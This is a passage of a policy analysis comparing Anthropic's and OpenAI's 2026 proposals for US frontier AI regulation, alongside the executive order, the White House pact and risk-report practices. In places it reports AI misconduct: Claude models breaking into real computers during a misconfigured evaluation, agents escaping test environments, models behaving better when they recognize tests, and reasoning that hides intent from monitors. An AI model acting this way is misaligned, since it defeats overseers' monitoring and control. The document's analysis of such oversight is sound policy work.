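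The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mostly to delay other parts of it. The amendments moved the start of rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and the start of rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. They also gave the AI Office more authority over products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. They did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

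| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Training computation | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Annual revenue | Over $500 million for the main duties | Over $500 million for the main duties | No minimum |
| Outside check | None required | None required | External evaluators under the voluntary Code; Commission can evaluate |
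| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes, from the EU market |

### The executive order and its voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, the day OpenAI published its blueprint. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a review of new models.

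The agencies would develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The 30 days cover only the period before those partners get access, so more than a month could pass between the government's first access and the public launch.

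By its own terms, this part of the order does not authorize a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. According to an analysis in Just Security, a legal journal, the president would have needed a statute to create such a requirement, and the order does not invoke one.

The review is also much narrower than what the developers proposed, covering cyber capabilities but not biological weapons or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The order also relies on existing budgets.

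### How the administration has cleared models in practice

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute at New York University, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models entirely, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

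On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Federal officials reportedly thought the model was about as capable as Anthropic's models. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reports that Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI said this arrangement should not become the norm, partly because it kept the model from people who defend computer systems. On July 8, 12 days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

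CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) reported that administration officials had started deciding which companies could get early access to future models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these customers themselves. The report relied on two unnamed people, and a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases by private companies.

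These accounts suggest that a developer shows officials its model and launch plans in advance. The officials may ask it to release the model first to a limited group of customers they have vetted, and later tell it when they no longer object to a wider release. The developer does not need a license to go ahead, but what happened to Anthropic gives it a reason to cooperate.

The legal basis is weak. The action against Anthropic rested on export control law, which Congress wrote to restrict what foreigners can obtain, not to decide whether a product is safe for Americans. The limits on GPT-5.6 rested on a request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that Congress has not explicitly authorized the system as a whole and that the export controls implicitly threaten every later model.

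Just Security may have been too optimistic in expecting the courts to stop any attempt at a permit system without a plausible statutory basis. If a company agrees to a government request, there may be no formal decision for a judge to overturn. If the government uses export controls instead, the company has few ways to challenge them, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

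Critics on the right have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day GPT-5.6 launched, argued that the order had created an involuntary preapproval system, regardless of its wording. In December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that the licensing regime in Senator Schiff's bill would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing.

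This fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, though OpenAI could have released the model without breaking a licensing law. How the system has worked since then is less clear. The public evidence consists of one forced withdrawal and one delayed launch, both from before the administration finished its voluntary review framework at the start of August.

The White House has not published that framework. It met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on August 4 and had no plan to make the details public, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). On September 1 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies for information about the framework's contents, participants and legal basis. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) says the framework covers certain models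 whose code is not public. If so, it may not apply to models that anyone can download, even though these are the hardest to withdraw.

The framework was still secret by mid-October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell a security decision from a political one. The Center for American Progress, where Conner works, worries that officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's model while a competitor the president had invested in released its own. These examples are hypothetical, but when the administration restricted Anthropic's models, it was already in a legal fight with the company, which the Defense Department had tried to designate a supply chain risk.

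The think tank wants Congress to consider giving the government a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The administration has already kept models from the public, so a law on blocking deployments could limit officials' power as well as add to it, if the law included published criteria and a right of appeal. That helps explain why Amodei's November proposal asked for a defined administrative process. OpenAI's June plan, in which an evaluator could only make recommendations, would have given the federal government a weaker role than the one OpenAI had to accept three weeks later.

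### The Joint Commitment

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The document describes four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

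- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they hack into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

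The external assessment is closer to a compliance audit than to an independent evaluation, because it tests only whether the company's controls work as intended. That is still useful, because agents escaped their test environments over the summer.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It has no penalties, and the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented it as a first step.

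In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin notes that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies as deputy director of the federal committee on foreign investment, writes that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The word "will" appears only where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

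Martin thinks this exception could be significant. Amodei had asked the government to relax competition law so that developers could cooperate on safety, and companies might read the president's signature as a sign that federal officials would not object. Martin argues that the agreement otherwise leaves the companies' incentives unchanged, because they still have to choose between spending money on safety and spending it on more capable models, and they lose nothing by breaking the pledge.

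The White House obtained similar but more detailed voluntary commitments from the companies in 2023. The companies' records on keeping them were uneven, and protection of model weights was among the weakest areas. The new document does not mention protecting weights among its four layers.

The September text set no deadlines. On December 3, the administration's AI task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and they agreed on some deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, Stan reports.

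The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The dates make the pledge easier to check, since outsiders can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder for them to learn what the auditor found, because none of these commitments requires a company to publish the results.

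## Which companies, models and risks would the proposals cover?

The Joint Commitment applies to the six companies that signed it, but a law needs a general test for who must comply. Anthropic's proposal gives specific numbers for this test, while OpenAI's leaves them for policymakers to set.

### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

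A developer can estimate the computation before training starts. It depends on the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and the number of tokens, which are the fragments of words that the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. So a common approximation is:

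training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under Anthropic's threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. The model reaches the threshold at roughly 16.7 trillion tokens, though its abilities don't change suddenly at that point.

Now suppose that three invented companies each train the 20-trillion-token version.

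| Company | Annual AI revenue | Annual AI research spending | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, an established software company | $700 million | $400 million | Yes, because of its revenue |
| Birch, a startup with rich investors | $40 million | $1.3 billion | Yes, because of its spending |
| Cedar, a mid-sized developer | $300 million | $800 million | No |

Cedar is not covered, even though its model is identical to those of the other two companies. Alder and Birch could also avoid coverage by stopping training at 15 trillion tokens, provided they had no larger model.

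The money thresholds are low compared with the size of the leading developers. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, 130 times the threshold, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

Anthropic doesn't specify whether the count includes later rounds of training, or whether the rules would also apply to a covered developer's smaller models. It proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

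Both companies' proposals put the main duties on developers. CSIS notes that California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have placed obligations on computing providers. These providers could help check a developer's figures because they know how many processors it rented and for how long.

### OpenAI's open thresholds

OpenAI describes in words who would be covered, and the description differs for each duty. "Large frontier developers" would need annual compliance audits. Developers above "specified capability thresholds" would need periodic technical assessments, and only the "most capable" models would need a CAISI evaluation before release. Policymakers would also have to decide how much a model could change before it needed a new evaluation.

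OpenAI wants Congress to build on the state laws, so Congress might borrow the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold from California and New York. That threshold would cover none of the three invented companies.

There is a reasonable case for waiting, since a number written into a statute is hard to change and CAISI has yet to build up its expertise. But without numbers, it's hard to judge OpenAI's claim that its framework would avoid unnecessary barriers for startups. In a line-by-line review of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) argues that the claim depends entirely on where the threshold is set and who pays for compliance.

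### The risks on each list

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Is there an accepted way to measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Useful tests, but no agreed method |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Useful tests, but no agreed method |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | No | Yes | Useful tests, but no agreed method |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misalignment | Not listed separately | Yes | No |
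| Automated AI research, or progress towards recursive self-improvement | Yes | Yes | No |

Anthropic chose risks that it considers severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a law drafted in 2023 or 2024 could easily have missed the most important dangers, because nobody knew what form they would take. He thinks cyber risks are already here, biological risks may come soon, and serious risks from AI acting on its own may come not long after.

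Anthropic doesn't explain why it left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that a pathogen can spread from person to person after a small release, while a nuclear weapon requires materials that are very hard to get. The omission is still odd, because the framework Anthropic publishes to comply with California's law covers all three.

Because OpenAI lists misalignment separately, a developer would have to look for misaligned behavior before it led to a loss of control. A model can be misaligned while its developer still has full control of it, for example if it cheats on tasks or hides its mistakes.

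The list also affects when a government could block a model. Under the draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October, the government could do so only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Automated research is not among those grounds, but the bill has other provisions on it, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, counts among the bill's few improvements over a rival bill.

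Khan objects more broadly that OpenAI's list leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses. She calls the focus on catastrophes defensible but convenient for OpenAI, because the omitted harms are the everyday ones that most AI regulation covers and that cost a company money year after year. The list also includes some of the hardest risks to measure, which makes it harder to administer than its short length suggests.

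Cyber capability is probably the easiest to test because an evaluator can put a model in an isolated network and see whether it breaks into the other machines. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so evaluators rely on substitutes such as expert questions and harmless laboratory tasks. Khan says that even these fields lack agreed methods. Two evaluators could give the same model different tasks and tools and reach different conclusions about it.

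Loss of control is harder to assess because it depends on what a model would do in situations that the evaluator can't fully reproduce. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. On recursive self-improvement, OpenAI says that policymakers "lack reliable ways to measure progress". A developer can count how much of its code AI writes, but that doesn't measure how much faster its research is going, because researchers may still be waiting for computing power or experimental results.

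Khan argues that a duty to monitor something can't bind anyone until there is a way to measure it. This seems too strong, because a law could require developers to hand over whatever figures they already collect, though it couldn't easily set a limit based on them. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the missing measurements with the developers' help and partly from their data. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous, which would give the developers a lot of influence over a law that looks neutral.

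### Dangerous models below the threshold

A computation threshold works only while dangerous abilities require a lot of computation. If a dangerous model takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2026, and better training methods halve that requirement every year, the same abilities would take 10²⁵ FLOP by 2028 and half that by 2029. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model with too little computation to be covered.

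A model's size is a poor guide to whether the rules would apply, because some large models already take little computation to train. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, reported that its 2025 model Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters but used only 32 billion of them for each token. It trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens. Only the parameters in use count towards the computation, so the total comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of Anthropic's threshold. Kimi K2 was, however, less capable than the best American models of its time.

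Distillation widens the gap. In Anthropic's July statement on open-weight models, Amodei writes that distillation takes much less computation than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. The computation used to train the original model presumably wouldn't count towards the copy's total, though Anthropic's framework doesn't address this.

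One alternative is to regulate companies instead of models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate developers based on criteria such as their total annual spending on AI research or computation. Such rules would cover a company that spent $2 billion a year on many efficient models, even if none of them crossed 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic's test would not cover that company, because a developer has to meet both a spending threshold and a computation threshold. Company-based rules like these would still miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

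Capability thresholds address the danger more directly, and The Next Web describes the rules OpenAI asked Congress for in September as capability-based. Developers already use such thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of 12 companies, found that most describe dangerous levels of capability and use evaluations to check whether a model has reached them. Kahn reports that in August, OpenAI said its then-unreleased model Astra posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own framework. A law could impose duties based on such a finding, however much computation the model took.

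No one can know whether a model crosses a capability threshold until someone tests it. A law requiring full testing of every model would burden thousands of developers whose models are harmless. OpenAI's November proposal for limits on superintelligence also has a measurement problem. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has left open how a developer would pass it.

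It looks more workable to use computation to decide which models automatically get a full evaluation, and to let an agency bring in a smaller model if a quick test or an incident suggests it is dangerous. The European Commission already has a similar power. Anthropic accepts that a capability threshold may make sense over time, but evidence from efficient training and distillation suggests that the law should include one from the start.

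### Open-weight and foreign models

In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. After reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, defended open weights in a letter to the government. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

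In his July statement, Amodei denies that Anthropic ever wanted a ban. He argues that banning business use would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals, who could download the models anyway. He wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, from any country. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

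He disagrees with the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that in biology, a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. He thinks testing should settle such questions.

Testing before release matters more for open-weight models because the developer can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them. Khan points out that OpenAI's rule on reporting incidents relies on developers being able to see what their deployed models are doing. Developers of open-weight models often can't, so the rule would largely exempt them in practice.

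Anthropic's financial thresholds could also exempt a company that gives its best model away. Such a company may earn little from the model, and if it also spent less than $1 billion on research, it would be in Cedar's position.

Foreign developers are even harder to cover. An American law can set conditions for selling a model in the United States, but it can't easily stop a company in Beijing from putting weights on a server in China. OpenAI's blueprint would ban unevaluated frontier systems from federal devices and stop agencies from buying products that rely on such systems for sensitive work. These rules would protect the government and give foreign developers a reason to seek an evaluation, but they wouldn't affect anyone who wanted to misuse their models.

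Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to agree to it. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it would be in China's interest too. Until China agrees, he relies on chip export controls and action against distillation to keep Chinese developers behind. Those measures might gain time, but they wouldn't make an open-weight model safe once its developer had published it.

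### Would the rules entrench the largest companies?

Sacks's objection that compliance is a fixed cost applies most clearly to companies near the threshold. If the rules cost every covered developer $30 million a year, that would be less than 0.05% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its August rate. It would be 75% of Birch's revenue, though only about 2% of what Birch spends on research.

The proposals are usually said to cover very few companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* says a small number of companies exceed Anthropic's thresholds, and Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. According to Kahn, Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage.

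This answers the objection for small companies but not for those trying to catch up. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED disagreed, noting that competitive models now take billions of dollars to develop and that a handful of promising startups could reach it. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* describes the result as a "permissioned frontier", where small companies can experiment freely until they become serious competitors. Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that companies reach at that point.

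A company that can spend $1 billion a year on research can probably afford the expense itself, but delay could do more harm. A large developer can keep selling its existing models while it waits for an evaluation, but a startup with a single model may have nothing else to sell. Sacks predicts that requiring an agency to approve models would create long queues, which he says would handicap the United States against China. OpenAI's deadline for CAISI would avoid the queue, but some models would be released before anyone had finished checking them.

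Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, which large chains probably find easier to follow. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars. Computing power already costs too much for most companies to develop frontier models, and compliance would add fairly little to that cost. Congress could reduce newly covered companies' remaining disadvantage by giving them extra time to comply, without exempting their most dangerous models from testing.

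## What would developers have to publish about their testing?

Under Anthropic's proposal, a covered developer would test its models for the four risks Anthropic lists and publish the results in a safety framework, system cards and risk reports. It would also report serious incidents to a government agency, but not to the public. OpenAI proposes much the same in its blueprint, in far fewer words. In her review of that blueprint, Khan considers publication the requirement Congress could put into effect most quickly, because the companies' own documents, California's law and the EU's Code of Practice already provide templates.

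### Safety frameworks

A developer's safety framework would have to identify the models it covers and describe the tests, safeguards and standards the developer uses for each risk. It would also have to explain how the developer changes the framework and name the corporate officer primarily accountable for carrying it out. This gives the agency somebody to question, though the proposal doesn't make that officer individually liable. Every year the developer would certify to the agency that it had followed the framework.

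These minimum contents don't include a level of danger at which a developer must act. Each company would set its own and could later change it, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In February, the policy's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons was a model that could "significantly help" threat actors make them, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. In May, Anthropic changed the threshold to a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, saying that this better tracked the threat. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company reported in August that its models may significantly help such groups but do not meet the new threshold.

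Under the February wording, Anthropic might have had to conclude that it had crossed the threshold. The new wording may still be the better measure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), calls it a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. He no longer takes such thresholds literally, because he expects a developer to adjust one if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Under the law Anthropic proposes, a company could truthfully certify compliance both before and after such a change.

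### System cards

The June framework describes the trigger for a system card in two ways. Its introductory text calls for a card whenever a developer releases a covered model or adds a major new capability. The detailed provision is narrower. It applies only when a developer offers a model for general access, and only if one of two things is true for at least one of the four risks:

- The model is materially more capable than any the company has deployed before.
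- Its safeguards are materially weaker than those on an earlier model of similar or greater capability.

Besides summarising the tests and the model's behavior, the card would explain whether the release changes the company's earlier assessments of risk.

The difference between the two triggers could matter for a model like Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in September, covers all four risks. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 in biology and chemistry, was at or slightly above its level in AI research, and matched or exceeded it on every cyber test in the card. A developer could argue that none of this made Opus 5.5 "materially more capable", in which case the detailed provision would not have required a card. Readers would then have missed some useful warnings. For example, in tests without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses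 in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

The detailed provision also excludes limited releases, because it applies only to "general access". OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June, but the provision would not have required a card until the broad launch.

Anyone with an account can try to reproduce some of a system card's results on the released model, but they can't repeat the tests that Anthropic ran on a version with reduced safety training. They also can't check Anthropic's finding that AI has not yet doubled the pace of AI development, because that finding depends on the company's internal records.

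### Risk reports

A risk report would cover a developer's models together, including any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. For each of the four risks, it would describe what the models can do, how that could lead to a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic thinks reports may need to appear more often than every six months if progress accelerates.

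Under Anthropic's proposal, a reader of the public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning and "reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with all of the developer's information. The developer could therefore withhold a detail that would not change the conclusion, such as a model's exact size, but not the fact that an important safeguard had failed.

Only someone who has seen both versions can tell whether the public one meets this standard, because readers of the public version alone don't know what is missing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came close to making that check in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). With access to the private version and extensive other data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it found it plausible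 that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic thought they had not.

The proposed standard requires only a similar overall conclusion, and METR's was similar to Anthropic's. But they disagreed about the threshold, and crossing it is meant to trigger further precautions. A report could therefore meet the standard and still mislead readers about whether those precautions are due. METR's extra data went well beyond the full text of the report, so the redactions may not explain the disagreement.

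Anthropic's voluntary policy is less strict than the law proposed in its June framework, which would require regular outside reviews even of reports with few redactions. The policy commits the company to a review only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, one that could double the pace of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the second condition "a very high bar". Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review.

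### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is the fullest document of this kind so far. It is 186 pages long and covers events up to July 15, about a month before publication. It meets several of the June framework's requirements. Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it does not plan to release. It also rated the remaining risk for each threat it assessed.

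The report's main chapters cover misalignment, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons, but not cyberattacks. The June framework would require every report to assess the risk of offensive cyber operations, so Anthropic's report would probably not comply with the law Anthropic proposed. The company publishes cyber results in its system cards, but these do not replace an assessment of the risk from all its models together. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to include, but finds the omission odd.

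The ratings are hard to check because they have no strict definitions. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", while saying that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz read the same public text, found several of the arguments weak and leaned towards "medium". He and Anthropic may mean different things by these words. The June framework doesn't define a scale either, so two developers could describe the same danger differently and both comply.

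Many of the facts in the report are more useful than the ratings. For example, it discloses a training error that affects monitoring. Developers often monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but if they reward or penalise that reasoning during training, the model may learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic found that this reasoning had accidentally influenced the training signal in an estimated 5.1% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, compared with 0.2% of Claude Opus 4.6's. Outsiders cannot verify these figures, but they can use them to judge how far to rely on Anthropic's monitoring, and can see in the next report whether the problem has gone away. Mowshowitz was initially skeptical of risk reports but changed his mind because this one contained so much information that Anthropic did not have to release.

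Publication rules cannot make developers disclose problems they have not found, as the most serious disclosure shows. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges there in that time. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging. After finding the gap, Anthropic used another model to search the transcripts. Staff then read the 62 high-risk ones that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

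The gap already existed when Anthropic published its first risk report in February, but the report did not mention it because the company had not considered those platforms a source of risk. Anthropic now says the risk in February was "low", not "very low" as it had stated. A reader with full access to the February report would have reached the same mistaken conclusion as everyone else. If developers publish regularly, they can correct each report in the next one, and readers can see how often they do.

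Some risks may be missing from a developer's report because the developer hasn't thought to track them. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* discusses how misalignment could spread between AI systems while they are in use, for instance through stored memory. According to the paper, only Anthropic had explicitly addressed this, in a report on Mythos. The June framework would require developers to describe "the threat models being tracked", which leaves them mostly free to choose which risks to track.

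### Who decides what to leave out

Anthropic's proposal would let developers redact trade secrets, information whose release would materially compromise public safety or security, and anything the law requires them to withhold. They could redact only as much as necessary and would have to note the nature of each redaction.

Such a note may not tell readers much. The contents page of Anthropic's February report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]". In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had removed some commercially sensitive text because the public would benefit too little to justify publishing it. That judgment may have been right, but Anthropic was weighing its own commercial interest against the public's.

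OpenAI's blueprint allows "appropriate redactions" for security, trade secrets and proprietary information, and Khan objects that these categories are broad enough to cover almost anything. The developer would write the framework and the report and then decide what to withhold. The annual compliance audit would not check whether the report is complete. Khan wants the law to specify what a report must contain and how often developers must publish one. She also wants developers to file an unredacted copy confidentially with a regulator, and someone to rule on disputed redactions.

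Under Anthropic's proposal, an independent evaluator would read the full report and say publicly whether the redactions were appropriate, but could not order the developer to restore a passage. The agency might be able to argue that the developer had not published the report "as required", though the framework does not explicitly give it a role in policing redactions or a right to the unredacted text.

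An incident that Anthropic removed from the August report shows why a ruling could matter. The company gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and had it check a draft for omissions and excessive redactions. The review rated one fully redacted incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and suggested publishing a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not publish the incident. A model's review of its own developer is weak evidence, but without this one, readers would not have known that the redacted incident was important. Neither company's proposal would have let them appeal the redaction.

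### Reporting incidents to the government

Anthropic would give a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the agency. The period would start when the developer discovered the incident or learned facts that gave it reason to believe one had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone takes a covered model's weights without authorization, or deliberately and maliciously alters them.
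- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The first is stricter than California's rule, which counts the theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. The agency would share reports with other federal bodies and national laboratories, but the reports would be exempt from public records laws.

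Anthropic's list would leave out some of the incidents that alarmed people in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the three break-ins by Claude models that the company disclosed in July, and a fourth that it found later. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Breaking into somebody else's computers is not on the list, and would count only if it led to one of the listed harms or if the model had also deceived Anthropic to evade its controls.

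A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident is fair to companies that look for problems, but it doesn't require them to look. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident in August, while collecting material for METR. It had happened in January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Under its proposal, a report on the January incident would have been on time if it had arrived within 15 days of the discovery in August.

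### OpenAI's shorter list

OpenAI proposes several of the same duties and leaves most of the details to Congress.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, with an accountable officer and annual certification | Yes |
| Report on each model | System card, with defined triggers | "Transparency reports", with no stated trigger |
| Report on all models together | At least every six months | Not specified |
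| Incident reports | Four kinds, to a government agency within 15 days | Broader categories, with no deadline or named recipient |
| Redactions | Three grounds, and the developer must note them | Security, trade secrets and proprietary information |

Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would publish transparency reports explaining how they evaluate severe risks, apply safeguards, decide whether to deploy and track progress towards recursive self-improvement. They would also have to explain why any remaining risk is appropriately managed. The content is similar to that of Anthropic's risk report, but OpenAI sets no standard for how much a reader should be able to understand.

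OpenAI's list of incidents is broader in one way, because it includes "dangerous model behavior", which could easily cover breaking into a stranger's computer. But it applies to incidents "involving deployed models", and a court might not regard a model under test as deployed. OpenAI's September proposal for notifying the victims of such break-ins fits the Claude incidents better.

Khan expects a long fight over definitions. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the definition of an incident that companies must report was still not settled. Anthropic's narrower categories might avoid some of that delay, but could also miss incidents that people would want to know about.

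### How good are the existing documents?

Researchers had begun to score developers' disclosures before these proposals appeared. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 52%. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would accept or say which capabilities would make them pause development.

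*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers more subjects, including training data and how people use the models. It scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Many of the questions and some of the companies changed between the two years, so the fall doesn't prove that the same companies became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, which suggests that companies are choosing to withhold much of this information.

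Both studies came out before Anthropic's first risk report, so they don't show whether disclosure improved in 2026. They also grade what companies write, not whether it is true, so a company could raise its score by writing a better framework, even if its staff ignored it.

### Keeping the reports truthful

Anthropic would prohibit "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about compliance with a safety framework, required evaluations or required disclosures. It is unclear whether "intentionally" also applies to "materially misleading". If it does, an honest mistake like the one in Anthropic's February report would be legal. Otherwise, a report that misled people by accident could break the law. Applying it to both seems better, because a company that expected a fine for every error it admitted would have a reason not to look for errors.

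The agency could also seek civil penalties from a developer that failed to conduct a required evaluation, publish a safety framework or report an incident. That list omits system cards and risk reports. Failing to publish one would be a violation under the agency review that Anthropic offers as an option. If Congress did not adopt that option, the law might have no clear penalty for skipping a risk report.

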